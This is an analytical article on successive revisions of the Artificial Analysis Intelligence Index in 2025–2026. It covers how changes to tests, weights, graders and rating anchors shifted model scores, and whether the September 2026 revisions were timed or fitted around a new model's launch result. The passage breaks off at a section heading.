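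The disadvantage is that the index combines ratings from different dates. Suppose a new model had joined in July with a rating of 1780. It would have led Fable 5 by 24 points in the live table, but received only 12.8 index points for the test, while Fable 5 stayed at 13.2. The index would therefore have ranked the two models in the wrong order on that component. The 0.4-point error is small, but it could grow if the live ratings kept drifting.

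Freezing also means outsiders can't rebuild the official total from the published results. Sebastian Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model architectures, calculates category scores from the numbers on each model's page. But he copies the total, because the rating on the page may have changed since Artificial Analysis froze the value used in the total. He stores the total with its version and the date he copied it.

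Frozen ratings can also change. While keeping the version number at 4.0, Artificial Analysis revised GDPval-AA to cope better with occasional failures of the software environment in which models work, and then replaced the frozen ratings with the latest ones.

### The versions

| Version | In use from | Tests added | Tests removed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–1.3 | January 2024 | Not listed | Not listed | None |
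| 2.0 | 11 February 2025 | Not listed | Not listed | None |
| 2.1 | 5 August 2025 | IFBench, AIME 2025 | MATH-500, AIME 2024 | None |
| 2.2 | 6 August 2025 | AA-LCR | None | None |
| 3.0 | 2 September 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | None | None |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | Saturation |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom, IFBench | Harder, more realistic agent tasks; IFBench saturated |
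| 4.1.1 | 6 August 2026 | None | None | More reliable grading |

The list has no details for the first 19 months, but Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) names the seven tests in version 2. They were MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which Hugging Face also used; AIME and MATH-500 (competition mathematics); LiveCodeBench and SciCode (programming); and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

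Most of the later additions test models on longer or more practical work. In AA-LCR, models answer questions about long documents. The Terminal-Bench tests have them complete tasks on a command line, and the τ tests have them act as customer-service agents. IFBench checks whether a model follows precise instructions, CritPt consists of unpublished research-level physics problems, and AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and penalises wrong guesses.

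Version 2.1 lasted one day, so scores copied for the same model on 4, 5 and 6 August 2025 could have come from three different sets of tests. Only five of the eight tests in version 2.2 had been in the index two days earlier. By version 4.1, only three of the original seven tests remained (GPQA, SciCode and Humanity's Last Exam), and together they made up 26% of the weight.

### January 2026: the top score falls from 73 to 50

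Version 4.0 lowered every leading model's score by more than 20 points. Aigazine had reported the leaders' scores under version 3.0, and The Decoder, an AI news site, gave the new ones:

| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 73 | 50 | −23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 | −21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 73 | 48 | −25 |

Gemini fell from a tie for first place to third, and from three points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 to one point behind. The new tests partly explain this. VentureBeat reported that AA-Omniscience contributed two components weighted at 6.25% each, one for accuracy and one based on the hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted not knowing. Gemini had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, against 43% and 58% for Claude. If the second component is 100 minus the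 hallucination rate, Gemini earned 0.0625 × (54 + 12), or 4.1 points, and Claude earned 0.0625 × (43 + 42), or 5.3. Claude also had a much higher rating on GDPval-AA, although Gemini did better on CritPt.

The case for removing the old tests was strong. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives AIME 2025 scores of 96.88% for GPT-5.2 and 96.68% for Gemini. (DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, has invested in Artificial Analysis.) If AIME 2025 made up a tenth of the index, it contributed 0.02 points to the gap between the two models' index scores. On CritPt, by contrast, GPT-5.2 led with 11.6%, so better models could score much higher.

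However, the leaders' total scores stayed about as close as before. The top three were within three points of each other under version 3.0 and within two under version 4.0. The DeepLearning.AI article also complained about how close the totals were, and noted that the leaders differed clearly only in a few areas, such as hallucination and document creation. The revision left room for future models to improve, but it did little to settle which current model was best overall.

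### June 2026: version 4.1 changes the gaps

On 9 June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9. A week later it had 60. Other models had larger drops, as a comparison with lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a copy of the version 4.0 table from 31 May, shows:

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | −5 |
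| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | −11 |

The comparison between the top three models barely changed. But Claude Opus 4.8's lead over Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, grew from 7 points to 13. Anyone using index scores to track the gap between open and closed models would have seen it nearly double in June, although none of these models had changed.

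The new weights were as follows:

| Category | Components and weights | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA v2 20%, τ³-Banking 14% | 34% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.1 16%, SciCode 8% | 24% |
| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam 12%, GPQA 6%, CritPt 6% | 24% |
| General | AA-Omniscience accuracy 8% and non-hallucination 4%, AA-LCR 6% | 18% |

Under version 4.0, each category counted for 25% of the index. The three tests that Artificial Analysis replaced or rebuilt in June made up half of the new index, and all three measure how well a model performs as an agent. This probably hurt Gemini, because in early June Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 1314 on the first version of GDPval-AA, 455 points behind GPT-5.5. At a 20% weight, a gap of that size amounts to more than 4.5 index points.

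Artificial Analysis had long held scores for most of these models on the tests it kept, so it could have estimated roughly which models would gain from more weight on agent tasks. Nothing suggests that it chose the weights to favour particular models. Its stated aim was to follow the shift towards agents, and the order of the top three and Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 stayed the same.

### Four operations behind one version number

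Version 4.1 combined changes that differ in how much they disturb a comparison and in how easily someone can repair it:

| Operation | What stays the same | What an old score needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a test | The other tests | A run of the old model on the new test |
| Reweighting | Every component score | Arithmetic |
| Regrading | The model's answers | The stored answers and the new grader |
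| Re-anchoring | The gaps between ratings | The size of the shift |

τ³-Banking differs from the test it replaced, τ²-Bench Telecom, more than the names suggest, so a high score on the old test is weak evidence of a high score on the new one. τ²-Bench Telecom had 114 tasks in which the model helped a simulated customer with phone problems. The software developer Simon Willison quoted a score of 93% on it for Kimi K2 Thinking, which left little room for higher scores. τ³-Banking has 97 tasks that require the model to find the right rule among about 700 policy documents and then make changes to a customer's account.

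Running old models on a new test usually makes them comparable with newer ones again, but Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions partly by testing them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a few other models of the time. Artificial Analysis warns that the test may be biased against those models and discourages comparing them directly with others on it. The test made up 12% of the version 4.1 index, so any such bias also affected the total score.

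Version 4.1 also reweighted AA-Omniscience, raising accuracy from 6.25% to 8% of the index and lowering the hallucination component to 4%. With the January results, Gemini 3 Pro Preview would earn 0.08 × 54 + 0.04 × 12, or 4.8 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 would earn 5.1. Claude's lead on this test shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.3 because accuracy now counts twice as much as avoiding wrong guesses.

Re-anchoring moves every rating by the same amount. This changes index scores because the 500 in the conversion formula stays fixed, but it makes no difference in a table of ratings, where only the gaps matter. If GDPval-AA had a 20% weight and an operator lowered all its ratings by 200 points, every model except those near the bottom of the scale would lose two index points.

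In June, Artificial Analysis set the performance of human experts at 1000 on GDPval-AA. In the same revision it replaced the single AI judge with a panel of three and raised the limit on a model's working steps from 100 to 250. The ratings therefore did not all move together:

| Model | Old scale | New scale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1932 | 1818 | −114 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1890 | 1638 | −252 |
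| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 1769 | 1531 | −238 |

Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 grew from 42 points to 180. Under the usual formula, that raises its chance of winning a comparison from 56% to 74%. The new judges, the longer runs or the other changes to the test must have caused the increase, along with some noise, since the old ratings had margins of about 35 points either way. The new anchor cannot have contributed to it.

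The human baseline is also hard to interpret. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, criticised the test on the day of the announcement for relying on AI judges and an unclear human rating. Taken literally, Fable 5's score of 1818 against the human baseline of 1000 means that the judges would prefer Fable 5's work to an expert's about 99 times in 100. That may be a fair summary of the judges' preferences, but human graders would need to confirm it. According to systems-analysis.ru, OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts about 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other about 71% of the time.

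### Regrading in version 4.1.1

The update of 6 August 2026 comes closest to showing the effect of regrading alone. Artificial Analysis (2026) had been using three models, from OpenAI, Alibaba and Google, to grade Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience. It replaced all three with GPT-5.6 Luna, after finding in trials that this model agreed well with human judgement. It also moved τ³-Banking to a newer version with corrected tasks and a better grader, which no longer failed some models that had recovered from a problem partway through.

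Most models moved by less than a point, and the same models stayed at the top. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 rose the most, by 2.7 points. The three tests with a new grader made up 30% of the index, so Muse Spark's average on them would have had to rise by 9 points to account for the whole increase. Some of the increase may have come from τ³-Banking instead, but Artificial Analysis did not publish the split. In June, the four best models with downloadable weights scored between 42 and 44, so a rise of 2.7 points could have moved a model from just below all four to above them.

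Artificial Analysis moved every published score to the new basis at once and gave the change its own version number. It had been less careful earlier in the year, when it changed the grader for AA-Omniscience and the judge for GDPval-AA during version 4.0. In both cases, Google had withdrawn the model that did the grading. An operator that uses another company's model as a grader can't always keep a test fixed.

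Those unnumbered changes, or a repeated run, might explain why published scores differ slightly. Under version 4.0, The Decoder reports 50 points for GPT-5.2, while *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports 51. The GDPval-AA ratings published by VentureBeat and DeepLearning.AI also differ by a few points.

### The stated margin of error

VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis puts the index's 95% confidence interval at less than ±1%, based on more than ten repeated runs of certain models. If 1% means one index point, the margin for the difference between two models is about 1.4 points. GPT-5.2's two-point lead over Gemini in January was probably real on those tests, but its one-point lead over Claude could have been due to chance.

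The margin covers repeated runs of the same model on the same tests under the same rules, but not revisions to the index. The leaders' scores fell by 21 to 25 points in January, more than twenty times the margin, and those of the five models above fell by 5 to 11 in June. Even the August regrading moved one model's score by nearly three times the margin. The drift that freezing hides is smaller. Fable 5's 62 rating points were worth 0.6 index points, which is within the margin.

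### A score without its version

To avoid these breaks, Artificial Analysis would have had to keep tests that no longer distinguished between the leading models. IFBench had stopped doing so by June 2026, and GPQA by September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it in version 4.2.

Replacing such tests causes problems for anyone who uses an old number. In its report on early 2025, Artificial Analysis described models scoring above 50 as having high intelligence, and estimated that the price of using such a model had fallen about 32-fold since September 2024. That comparison was sound if Artificial Analysis had scored the older models on the same version 2 tests, as its charts suggest. Eleven months after version 2 appeared, the top model scored about 50, so anyone who applied the old threshold to the new table would have concluded that hardly any model had high intelligence.

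When two scores are close, it is harder to notice that they come from different versions of the index. Claude Opus 5 led the index in August 2026 with 63 points under version 4.1.1. The page where Artificial Analysis announced Fable 5's launch score still shows 64.9. Fable 5 therefore looks almost two points better, but it scored 60 under version 4.1, and the August regrading moved most models by less than a point. Under the same version, Opus 5 was probably two or three points ahead.

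## September 2026: three index versions in one week

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, four weeks after version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index came into use. Artificial Analysis gave the new model 61 points, level with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A day later Artificial Analysis switched to version 4.2, under which Fable 5.1 led Astra by 57 to 55. On 7 September it switched to version 4.3, under which both models scored 53.

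| Model | 3 September (4.1.1) | 4 September (4.2) | 7 September (4.3) | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 57 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 55 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 51 | 47 | −14 |

(Opus 5's 63 dates from August, under the same version. Sol's 51 follows from the four-point lead over it that Artificial Analysis reported for Astra.)

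Every score fell, but Astra's fell less than the others. It gained five points on Fable 5.1, four on Opus 5 and six on Sol, while the gaps between those three models changed by no more than two points. Either version 4.1.1 had rated Astra too low relative to the other models, or the new versions rated it too high.

### New tests and new weights

Version 4.2 dropped GPQA, which was saturated, and added two tests. Artificial Analysis built one of them, AA-Briefcase, in which a model produces finished documents for a simulated business project with thousands of source files. Artificial Analysis compares models on a checklist of requirements, the quality of the analysis and presentation. It treats each comparison, including the checklist results, as a match between two models and fits one combined rating to all the matches.

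The other new test, GDP.pdf from Surge AI, has 100 tasks on long professional documents. A model earns credit for a task only if its answer meets every one of that task's criteria, and this rule magnifies small differences. The test has 1,275 criteria, or about 12.75 per task. If a model meets each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, it passes about 26% of tasks. If it meets each one 91.7% of the time, it passes about 33%. Those are close to the actual scores on 4 September, when Fable 5.1 had 26.2% and Astra 33.2%. (A model that misses one criterion is probably more likely to miss another in the same task, so the real difference per criterion must have been larger than 1.7 points.)

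Version 4.3 replaced τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA, which consists of 657 office workflows in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. A model receives partial credit for each workflow but scores zero if it breaks a rule, for instance by changing something it should have left alone. Artificial Analysis also moved from Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 4.0 and disclosed in its release post that it had changed the harness at the same time. The harness is the program that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results.

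| Component | 4.1.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | | 15% | 15% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| τ³-Banking | 14% | 5% | |
| AutomationBench-AA | | | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench | 16% | 10% | 10% (new edition) |
| SciCode | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| GPQA | 6% | | |
| CritPt | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 4% | 5% | 5% |
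| AA-LCR | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | | 10% | 10% |

Version 4.2 shifted 34% of the index's weight, including 25 percentage points to the two new tests. It also corrected errors in AA-LCR's answer key, gave slow SciCode programs more time to finish, and changed the sampling and the zero point of the two head-to-head ratings. Version 4.3 shifted only 15% of the weight, all by replacing an old test with a new one.

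Version 4.3 also changed how the GDP.pdf test handles images that are too large for a model's service. This change appears in Artificial Analysis's version history but not in the announcement's list of changes. Between 4 and 9 September, Astra's score on the test fell from 33.2% to 31% and Sol's fell from 28.2% to 27%, probably because of the new image handling. Astra's drop lowered its index score by about 0.2 points.

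### Where Fable 5.1's lead went

The published scores account for part of each narrowing. Multiplying the gap between the two models on a test by the test's weight, before and after the revision, gives that component's effect.

| Revision | Component | Fable 5.1's score minus Astra's | Effect on Fable 5.1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | GDP.pdf added at 10% | −7.0 | −0.70 |
| 4.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 cut from 16% to 10% | +1.5 | −0.09 |
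| 4.2 | AA-Briefcase added at 15% | Fable 5.1 ahead | Increase of unknown size |
| 4.2 | All other changes | Not stated | About −2.2, and more to offset AA-Briefcase |
| 4.3 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 replaced by 4.0 at 10% | +1.5, then −7.1 | −0.86 |
| 4.3 | All other changes | Not stated | About −1.1 |

The Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores come from Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. It lists 91.4% for Fable 5.1 at its maximum setting and 89.9% for Astra at its "high" setting, Astra's best result. Astra may have scored slightly lower at its maximum setting, which the index totals use.

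GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench explain about 0.8 of the three points by which Fable 5.1's lead over Astra first narrowed. The rest most likely comes from the cut in the combined weight of GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking from 34% of the index to 15%. If Fable 5.1 led Astra by 200 rating points on GDPval-AA, halving that test's weight took one point off its total lead. If it also led by 10 percentage points on τ³-Banking, the cut there took off another 0.9. These two leads are hypothetical because the text of the announcement does not give both models' scores on either test.

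A full set of scores would not recover the whole split, because the totals use frozen head-to-head ratings that may differ from the ratings now shown on a model's page. The exact contributions of AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA on 4 September can be recovered only from the operator's records.

Rounding also limits the calculation. A lead of five between two rounded scores may be anything from four to six, and a lead of two anything from one to three. The Terminal-Bench change might therefore explain nearly all of the second narrowing or less than half of it. If it explains only 0.86 of two full points, replacing τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA has to account for most of the rest. At a 5% weight, Fable 5.1's lead on the old test and its deficit on the new one would have to add up to about 23 percentage points. Astra scored 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA, and Artificial Analysis confirms that Fable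 5.1 scored lower, but the written announcement doesn't include the difference.

More of the figures are available for the comparison between Astra and Sol, which was the one that had surprised people. The table below multiplies Astra's lead over Sol on five components by their weights, using figures from the September announcements:

| Component | Astra's lead over Sol | Index points under 4.1.1 | Index points under 4.2 |
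|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 41 percentage points | +1.64 | +2.05 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 4 percentage points | +0.32 | +0.40 |
| AA-Briefcase | About 85 rating points | | +0.64 |
| GDP.pdf | 5 percentage points | | +0.50 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | About −45 rating points | −0.45 | −0.23 |
| Sum of these | | +1.5 | +3.4 |
| Published lead | | 0 | +4 |

Under 4.1.1, Astra must have lost about 1.5 points to Sol on the remaining tests, which cancelled its gains here. Under 4.2, it was slightly ahead on them. The most likely reason for the change is τ³-Banking, whose weight fell from 14% to 5%. If that test accounted for the whole 4.1.1 deficit, Astra scored about 11 percentage points below Sol on it, and the cut in weight gained Astra roughly one index point relative to Sol.

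Every measured change in the table helped Astra against Sol. This is less suspicious than it looks, because a new flagship model usually beats its predecessor on most tests, so most tests an operator might add would help it. The cuts to the weights of GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking deserve more attention, because Astra did worse than Sol on one of these tests and probably on the other.

Artificial Analysis observed that Astra took an average of 24 working steps per GDPval-AA task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1. Astra may have stopped before its documents were as thorough as the judges wanted. If so, its low rating reflected a real weakness on that kind of work, and the reason for halving GDPval-AA's weight has to be the test's general importance, not Astra's result.

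### Was Terminal-Bench 2.1 worn out?

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, which Artificial Analysis ran three times each. With scores around 90%, chance alone gives each model a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so Fable 5.1's 1.5-point lead over Astra was very weak evidence that it was the better model. The benchmarking company Vals AI ran the same test, and its *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reports the opposite order, with Astra at 87.3%, Sol at 85.8% and Fable 5.1 at 85.0%. The test is a fair candidate for removal because its top places reversed from one operator to another.

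Scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 were much further below 100% than on the old edition. Astra scored 59.1%, Fable 5.1 52.0%, Opus 5 49.0% and Sol 39.9%. The 19-point gap between Astra and Sol, both OpenAI models, added 1.9 points to Astra's lead in the index. Based on Vals AI's figures, their gap on the old edition would have added only 0.15 points, so the change of edition explains most of the two-point increase in Astra's lead over Sol between index versions 4.2 and 4.3.

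Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on the new edition is less secure. The test has 66 tasks with three attempts each, so the lead of 7.1 percentage points amounts to 14 attempts out of 198, with a standard error of up to 5 points. The harness changed along with the tasks, so it is unclear how much of the lead came from harder tasks and how much from a harness that happened to suit Astra better.

### Two texts at one address

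Artificial Analysis published an article about Astra on launch day and later replaced the text at the same web address. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quoted a passage from the original in which Astra "Sits beside GPT-5.6 Sol in Intelligence" with 61 points, five fewer than Fable 5.1, and also trails Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduced the original opening, where Artificial Analysis reported that Astra used fewer tokens than Sol for similar performance, but not few enough to offset its higher price.

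By 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had revised the article and now reported that Astra tied Fable 5.1 for first place on both of its main indices at a much lower cost. The second index, the Coding Agent Index, tests models together with the software that programmers use to run them.

| | Text of 3 September | Text of 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, Astra | 61 | 53 |
| Intelligence Index, Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 |
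| Intelligence Index, Sol | 61 | 47 |
| Coding Agent Index, Astra | 67 | 62 |
| Coding Agent Index, Fable 5.1 | 70 | 62 |
| Coding Agent Index, Sol | 65 | 55 |

When Artificial Analysis released version 4.3, it said it would soon move its Coding Agent Index to Terminal-Bench 4.0 as well, and it had done so by 9 September. On that index, Astra's lead over Sol grew from two points to seven, and its three-point deficit to Fable 5.1 disappeared.

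Even the cost figures are hard to compare across the two dates. Artificial Analysis calculates a model's cost per task by weighting each test's cost by its share of the index, so changing the set of tests changes the cost. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, a page saved while version 4.1.1 was in use, lists Astra at $1.67 per task. The text of 9 September lists it at $3.26, although OpenAI's prices were the same on both dates.

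The new text does not mention the score of 61 or name the index version that produced the 53. Its later date is accurate, but someone following a link from Willison's post would find an article that contradicts his quotation without explanation. Keeping the original below a dated update would have avoided this with almost no extra work.

### The operator's reasons

Artificial Analysis wrote in its announcement of version 4.2 that it had been planning and building parts of version 5 for months. Version 4 was eight months old, and the company had held back updates to keep the index stable through several major launches. It now felt that models were advancing too quickly to wait. It described 4.2 and 4.3 as early instalments of version 5 and said that each change "stands on its own merits" because it made tests more realistic, reduced saturation or made it harder for developers to train towards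 the questions.

Tests with private questions or answers, which serve the last of these aims, made up 40% of version 4.2, about double their share in 4.1, and 45% of version 4.3. AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience and CritPt accounted for the 40%, and AutomationBench-AA added the other 5% in version 4.3. GDP.pdf does not serve this aim, because its tasks are public, but its top score was 33%, so it was far from saturated.

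There is also good evidence that much of the work came before Astra. The page stored under version 4.1.1 already listed AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA among the tests Artificial Analysis ran outside the index, with AA-Briefcase results for 94 models. Building and running such a test takes time. Version 5, released on 27 October, also kept all four tests introduced in September, although it reduced GDP.pdf's weight to 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This is weaker evidence than the stored page, because Artificial Analysis had already called the tests part of version 5, and dropping them after seven weeks would have been awkward.

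Artificial Analysis gave the largest new weight to AA-Briefcase, a test on which Astra trailed Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Astra was not alone in first place on the index at any point in September. This suggests that the changes were not meant to help Astra overtake Fable 5.1.

The research group Epoch AI has its own index, which uses statistics to place many different tests on one scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra came first on it with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164 and Sol with 162. This supports the view that version 4.1.1 had underrated Astra, particularly against Sol. Epoch's results give less support to the way version 4.3 closed the gap between Astra and Fable 5.1, because much of that change came from a test of command-line work, and Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164 on Epoch's measure of software engineering.

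### The critics' case

Online critics of the revision objected to its timing. The operator changed the formula the day after publishing a result that people found hard to believe. The critics mostly accepted that the old index was poor, and many thought Astra was plainly better than Sol and had said so when the score of 61 appeared.

Their argument holds even if the operator acted in good faith. An operator that sees a surprising result looks for faults in its tests and usually finds some, because every set of tests has faults. When the result is expected, it is less likely to look, and the same faults remain. GPQA was about as saturated on 2 September as on 4 September. If Astra had scored 68 under version 4.1.1, the case for removing GPQA would have been just as strong, but the operator might not have hurried to act on it.

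The company had held back updates to avoid disturbing the index during major launches, but then released one during a major launch. It said the pace of recent releases influenced the timing. Its announcements do not discuss Astra's result, so it is unclear whether that result also influenced the timing, or the choice of tests and weights.

The sudden pair of releases had a precedent in August 2025, when Artificial Analysis released versions 2.1 and 2.2 on consecutive days. This makes hurried releases look like a habit of the company, but also shows that it had no release schedule to point to.

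### Why a second choice of formula favours the expected winner

Suppose models X and Y have these scores in three categories, and that people expect X to win:

| Model | Agents | Coding | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 70 | 56 |
| Y | 66 | 60 | 60 |

An operator could defend several sets of weights:

| Weights | Argument for them | X's lead |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | No category is special | 0 |
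| Half on agents, a quarter on each of the others | Agents are the fastest-growing use | −1.5 |
| Half on coding, a quarter on each of the others | Programmers use the models most heavily | +2.5 |
| Half on knowledge, a quarter on each of the others | Most people ask questions | −1.0 |

X's lead over Y averages zero across the four formulas, so an operator that picks a formula before testing the models favours neither. But if the operator sees the scores first and picks the formula that best matches expectations, X wins by 2.5 points. If people had expected Y to win, the same procedure would have put Y ahead by 1.5 points. The operator could honestly defend its weights in both cases.

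This can happen even if the operator tries only two formulas. Suppose two models are equally good, so that any formula has an even chance of putting either one first, and the operator changes its formula once if the expected winner doesn't lead. The expected winner then comes first in 75% of cases, 50% with the first formula and 25% with the second. Allowing a third formula would raise the total to 87.5%.

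Those figures assume that the formulas give unrelated results, but successive versions of an index share most of their tests. Versions 4.1.1 and 4.2 had 66% of their weight in common. If the leads under two formulas are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, a second attempt raises the expected winner's chance from 50% to only about 60%. The bias is smaller than with unrelated formulas, but it always helps the same model.

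The expected winner, X, may be the better model. A second attempt then makes the correct ranking more likely, but it also makes the index weaker evidence. Suppose each formula ranks the better of two models first 80% of the time. With one formula fixed in advance, X leads 80% of the time if it is better and 20% if it is worse, so a lead is four times as likely if X is better. With a second, independent attempt whenever X trails, X ends up ahead 96% of the time if it is better and 36% if it is worse, so a lead is only 2.7 times as likely if X is better.

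This matters even if Artificial Analysis followed no such rule. Readers cannot see what it would have done after a different result, so they cannot tell whether Astra's 53 should count as the first kind of evidence or the second.

### Checks that could tell a repair from a fit

A dated public plan would be the most convincing evidence, because Astra's score could not have affected the tests and weights of version 4.2 if Artificial Analysis had published them in August. A timestamped document shown to an outside auditor would be almost as convincing, and it would not reveal to developers which tests to train for. Artificial Analysis cites neither in its announcements. The stored model page is a partial substitute. It shows that two of the four new tests were ready, but it doesn't include any information about weights. It also shows that Artificial Analysis already had results for many models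 on AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA when it decided to add those tests.

Some critics proposed changing the index only on the first of January, April, July and October. This would stop the operator from bringing a revision forward because of an awkward result in September, but the operator could still choose the revision's content with September's results in mind. It would also keep saturated tests, such as Terminal-Bench 2.1, in the index until the next scheduled revision, however quickly new models arrived. Artificial Analysis has never kept to a fixed schedule. The gaps between its last few versions were five months, seven weeks, four weeks, and three days.

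An operator could address the choice of weights directly by listing every formula it considered and publishing the results under each. If Astra led Sol by at least three points under all of them, the operator's choice would not affect which of the two ranked higher. If Astra tied with Fable 5.1 under one formula and trailed by four points under the rest, readers would know how much the tie depended on the choice.

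Outsiders can do a small part of this. If the tie between Astra and Fable 5.1 at 53 is exact, removing GDP.pdf from version 4.3 and spreading its weight over the other tests would put Fable 5.1 ahead by about 0.8 points. Removing Terminal-Bench 4.0 instead would have nearly the same effect, and removing both would put Fable 5.1 ahead by about 1.8. Without AA-Briefcase, on which Fable 5.1 did better, Astra would lead. The tie therefore depends on which tests are included, though rounding could shift each of these margins by up to a point in either direction. Astra's six-point lead over Sol depends less on the selection. Terminal-Bench 4.0 contributed 1.9 points of it and GDP.pdf about 0.4, so Astra would still lead by about four to five points without them.

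Artificial Analysis applied the changes to every model, gave each version its own number and listed the weights. Its stated reasons fit the tests it removed, and Vals AI's results independently support replacing Terminal-Bench 2.1. On this evidence, the new selection of tests seems to correct flaws in the index. It is harder to judge whether the weights are fair, because the company explained why it prefers private tests but not why GDPval-AA should count for 10%. The timing was almost certainly a response to the September launches.

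### Business ties and a national competition

Artificial Analysis works with some of the companies whose products it tests. In November 2026 it announced that it had partnered with Google DeepMind to launch DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent evaluation, which tests office work with complex visual files. It runs AutomationBench-AA with Zapier, the software company that created the underlying benchmark. Its judging panels for AA-Briefcase use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with several judges on each panel to reduce any bias toward a judge's own model family.

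The dispute also reached South Korea, where the government had used the index in a competition to develop a national AI foundation model. In *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?*, 서 (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24 that Motif Technologies entered its Motif 3 model in the second round. The model scored 47 on the index, the highest of any entrant, but was eliminated in the overall assessment. The result set off an argument about "benchmaxing", the practice of tuning a model to score well on tests without making it better in general.

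Astra's score of 61 renewed that argument. 서 described calls to reconsider how the third round would use the index, and quoted Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University's AI research institute, who warned against relying too heavily on benchmarks. The article, published on 7 September, gave Astra's result under version 4.1.1, which Artificial Analysis had replaced three days earlier. Motif 3's score also predates version 4.3, so the fact that it matches GPT-5.6 Sol's 47 under that version does not show that the two models performed equally well.

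## October and November 2026: version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index

On 27 October 2026, seven weeks after version 4.3, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its index. Unchanged tests made up only 35% of the weight. Revised editions of three existing tests made up another 35%, and two new tests made up the remaining 30%.

| Component | 4.3 | 5.0 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 15% | Nothing |
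| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 5% | Nothing |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 10% | Nothing |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 5% | Weight only |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | 15% | 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 10% | Now HLE-Diamond, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions |
| CritPt | 10% | 10% | Corrected problems, a harder subset, a code tool |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | | 15% | New |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | | 15% | New |
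| GDPval-AA | 10% | | Removed |
| SciCode | 10% | | Removed |
| AA-LCR | 5% | | Removed |

FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, grades a change to a program on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. A change that fails any blocking check scores zero. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks that a model carries out on a command line, and a task passes only if every one of its checks does. Artificial Analysis adopted FrontierCode 2.0 on the day Cognition launched it, so outside researchers had no time to look for faults first.

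Two smaller revisions had come in between. According to its version history, Artificial Analysis replaced some of its AI judges in version 4.3.1. In version 4.3.2 it began fitting its head-to-head ratings with Crowd-BT, a form of the Bradley–Terry method that allows for judging errors. This tends to widen the gaps between ratings. Suppose one model wins 74% of its comparisons with another, and the judges report the wrong winner 10% of the time. The model's true win rate is then 80%, and its lead grows from 182 rating points to 241. On AA-Briefcase, this increase would add 0.4 points to its lead in the index.

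### The open-weight gap

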